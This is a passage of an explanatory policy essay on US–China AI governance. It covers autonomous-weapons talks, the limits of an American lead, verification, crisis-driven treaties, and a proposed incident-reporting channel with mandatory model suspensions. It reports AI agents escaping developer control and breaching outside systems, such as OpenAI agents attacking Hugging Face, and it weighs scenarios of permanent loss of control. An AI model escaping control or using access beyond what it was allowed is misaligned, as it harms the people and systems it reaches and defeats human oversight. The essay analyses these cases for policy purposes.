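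A month earlier, 163 states in a UN committee had voted for negotiations, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a few military powers could block all the others. The decision doesn't require any country to give up a weapon in the meantime.

The Council of Europe adopted a binding treaty on AI in 2024 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it doesn't specifically address the danger of human extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states have a duty to regulate that danger anyway, because international law protects the right to life and requires precautions against serious harm even when the science is uncertain. Lawyers dispute how far the duty of precaution extends. Even if the argument is right, no court can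 compel the United States or China to regulate.

### Could an American lead replace an agreement?

Many American officials would rather stay ahead of China than rely on its promises. Bessent said in November that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A lead helps with this danger because a country with better models can find and repair its own weaknesses first. Keeping a lead also requires no inspectors, and the leading country can slow down for a while without falling behind if it becomes worried.

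A lead is less useful against loss of control because the American lead is shorter than the extra year or two of safety research that Amodei hopes for. Scher and colleagues estimate it at about six months. The leader also has to spend that time on safety, but several American companies share the lead and are racing one another, so the government would probably have to force them to slow down.

Trying to stay ahead can also provoke the rival. Rendall and colleagues warn that a weaker state that is falling behind may be tempted to automate its decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union partly did this with its "dead hand" system. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States is not guaranteed to win the race.

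Skeptics of a pact with China often argue that China would cheat. American officials already accuse a Chinese developer of obtaining chips illegally. Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips. Inspections could reduce this suspicion. But in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a report from the British policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. If they are right, any agreement will depend on checks that keep this information secret, and those checks are still at the pilot stage.

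China may also see pacing as a way to hold it back. Xi complained to Biden in 2024 about American export controls, and Amodei, who wants companies to slow down, also wants those controls tightened. A pause that left both countries where they stood would preserve the American lead. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

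These two worries are hard to address together. Relaxing chip controls would show China that the aim was not containment, but the extra chips would help it advance faster if it cheated. Negotiators could relax the controls in stages, as inspectors accounted for more of China's chips.

Supporters of talks reply that both governments want to keep control of AI. Bessent has said that future discussions could cover uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Cooperation on these dangers is relatively easy because it gives neither country much of an advantage over the other. The shared interest is weaker for their own leading models, since each government can agree that people must control AI and still believe that its own developers already do.

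### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues expect serious international rules only after a crisis. They argue that the United States has no reason to restrain its industry through a treaty when it can regulate at home, and that institutions such as the UN can't force powerful states to act. A disaster could change this by making inaction worse for states than cooperation. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 led to new international safety rules, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks.

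They don't want a crisis, and they note that the response to COVID-19 was disjointed. They recommend preparing treaty texts, agreeing on unacceptable risks and building channels between governments in advance, because crisis responses tend to work better when institutions already exist.

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 gives their view some support. It caused little damage, and within three months the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel. But this doesn't show that a larger disaster would produce a larger agreement. Each government might blame the other, especially after a cyberattack whose origin was unclear. An agreement would also come too late if an AI system had already permanently escaped human control.

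### Could an incident channel grow into a limit?

The two governments have not published a definition of an incident, although the definition would greatly affect what they had to report. Experts interviewed by VOA before the Shenzhen talks suggested different definitions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital.

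| Event | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, an American company | Counts | Probably doesn't count |
| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian government health portal | Doesn't count | Depends on the damage |
| A developer loses control of agents that stay inside its own test systems | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
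| An escaped agent shuts down a Chinese hospital | Counts | Counts |

The third row matters most for limits on development because a loss of control during testing could warn both countries before anyone is hurt. Governments would also find this kind of event the hardest to share information about, since a full report might reveal what the model can do and how its developer trains it.

Triolo points out that the United States and China would each first need rules requiring their main AI companies to report serious incidents to the government, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Companies have reasons not to report, since their disclosures can be used against them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, for example, cites the company's own reports of losing control of its agents. Courts and journalists often make American failures public anyway, but the United States would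 depend more on the Chinese government, or on spies, to learn about Chinese ones.

Even a working communication channel may fail during a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Chernobyl is a more hopeful comparison. The Soviet Union admitted the accident only after a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. Five months later, countries adopted a convention requiring prompt notice of any accident likely to spread dangerous radiation across borders, and in 1994 they added one on the safety of nuclear power plants. Reporting did lead to common safety rules, though not to a cap on the number of reactors. Neighbouring countries could also measure the radiation themselves, whereas nobody outside an AI company can detect a failure that stays in its test systems.

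A channel for reporting incidents could also limit AI development if a report obliged the developer to act. For example, the two governments could agree that after a serious loss of control, a developer must suspend the model until it has shown them that it has fixed the cause. OpenAI voluntarily paused training after its agents escaped, so the rule would require little more than a leading developer has already done. It would also apply equally to both countries, without fixing which of them is ahead.

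But a possible suspension gives developers another reason to hide incidents. Suppose a suspension costs a developer $1 billion, and its government discovers one in five hidden incidents and then suspends the model anyway. Reporting an incident is cheaper than hiding it only if the fine for hiding it exceeds $4 billion. A government could fine its own companies that much, but nobody could fine a government that helped a company conceal an incident.
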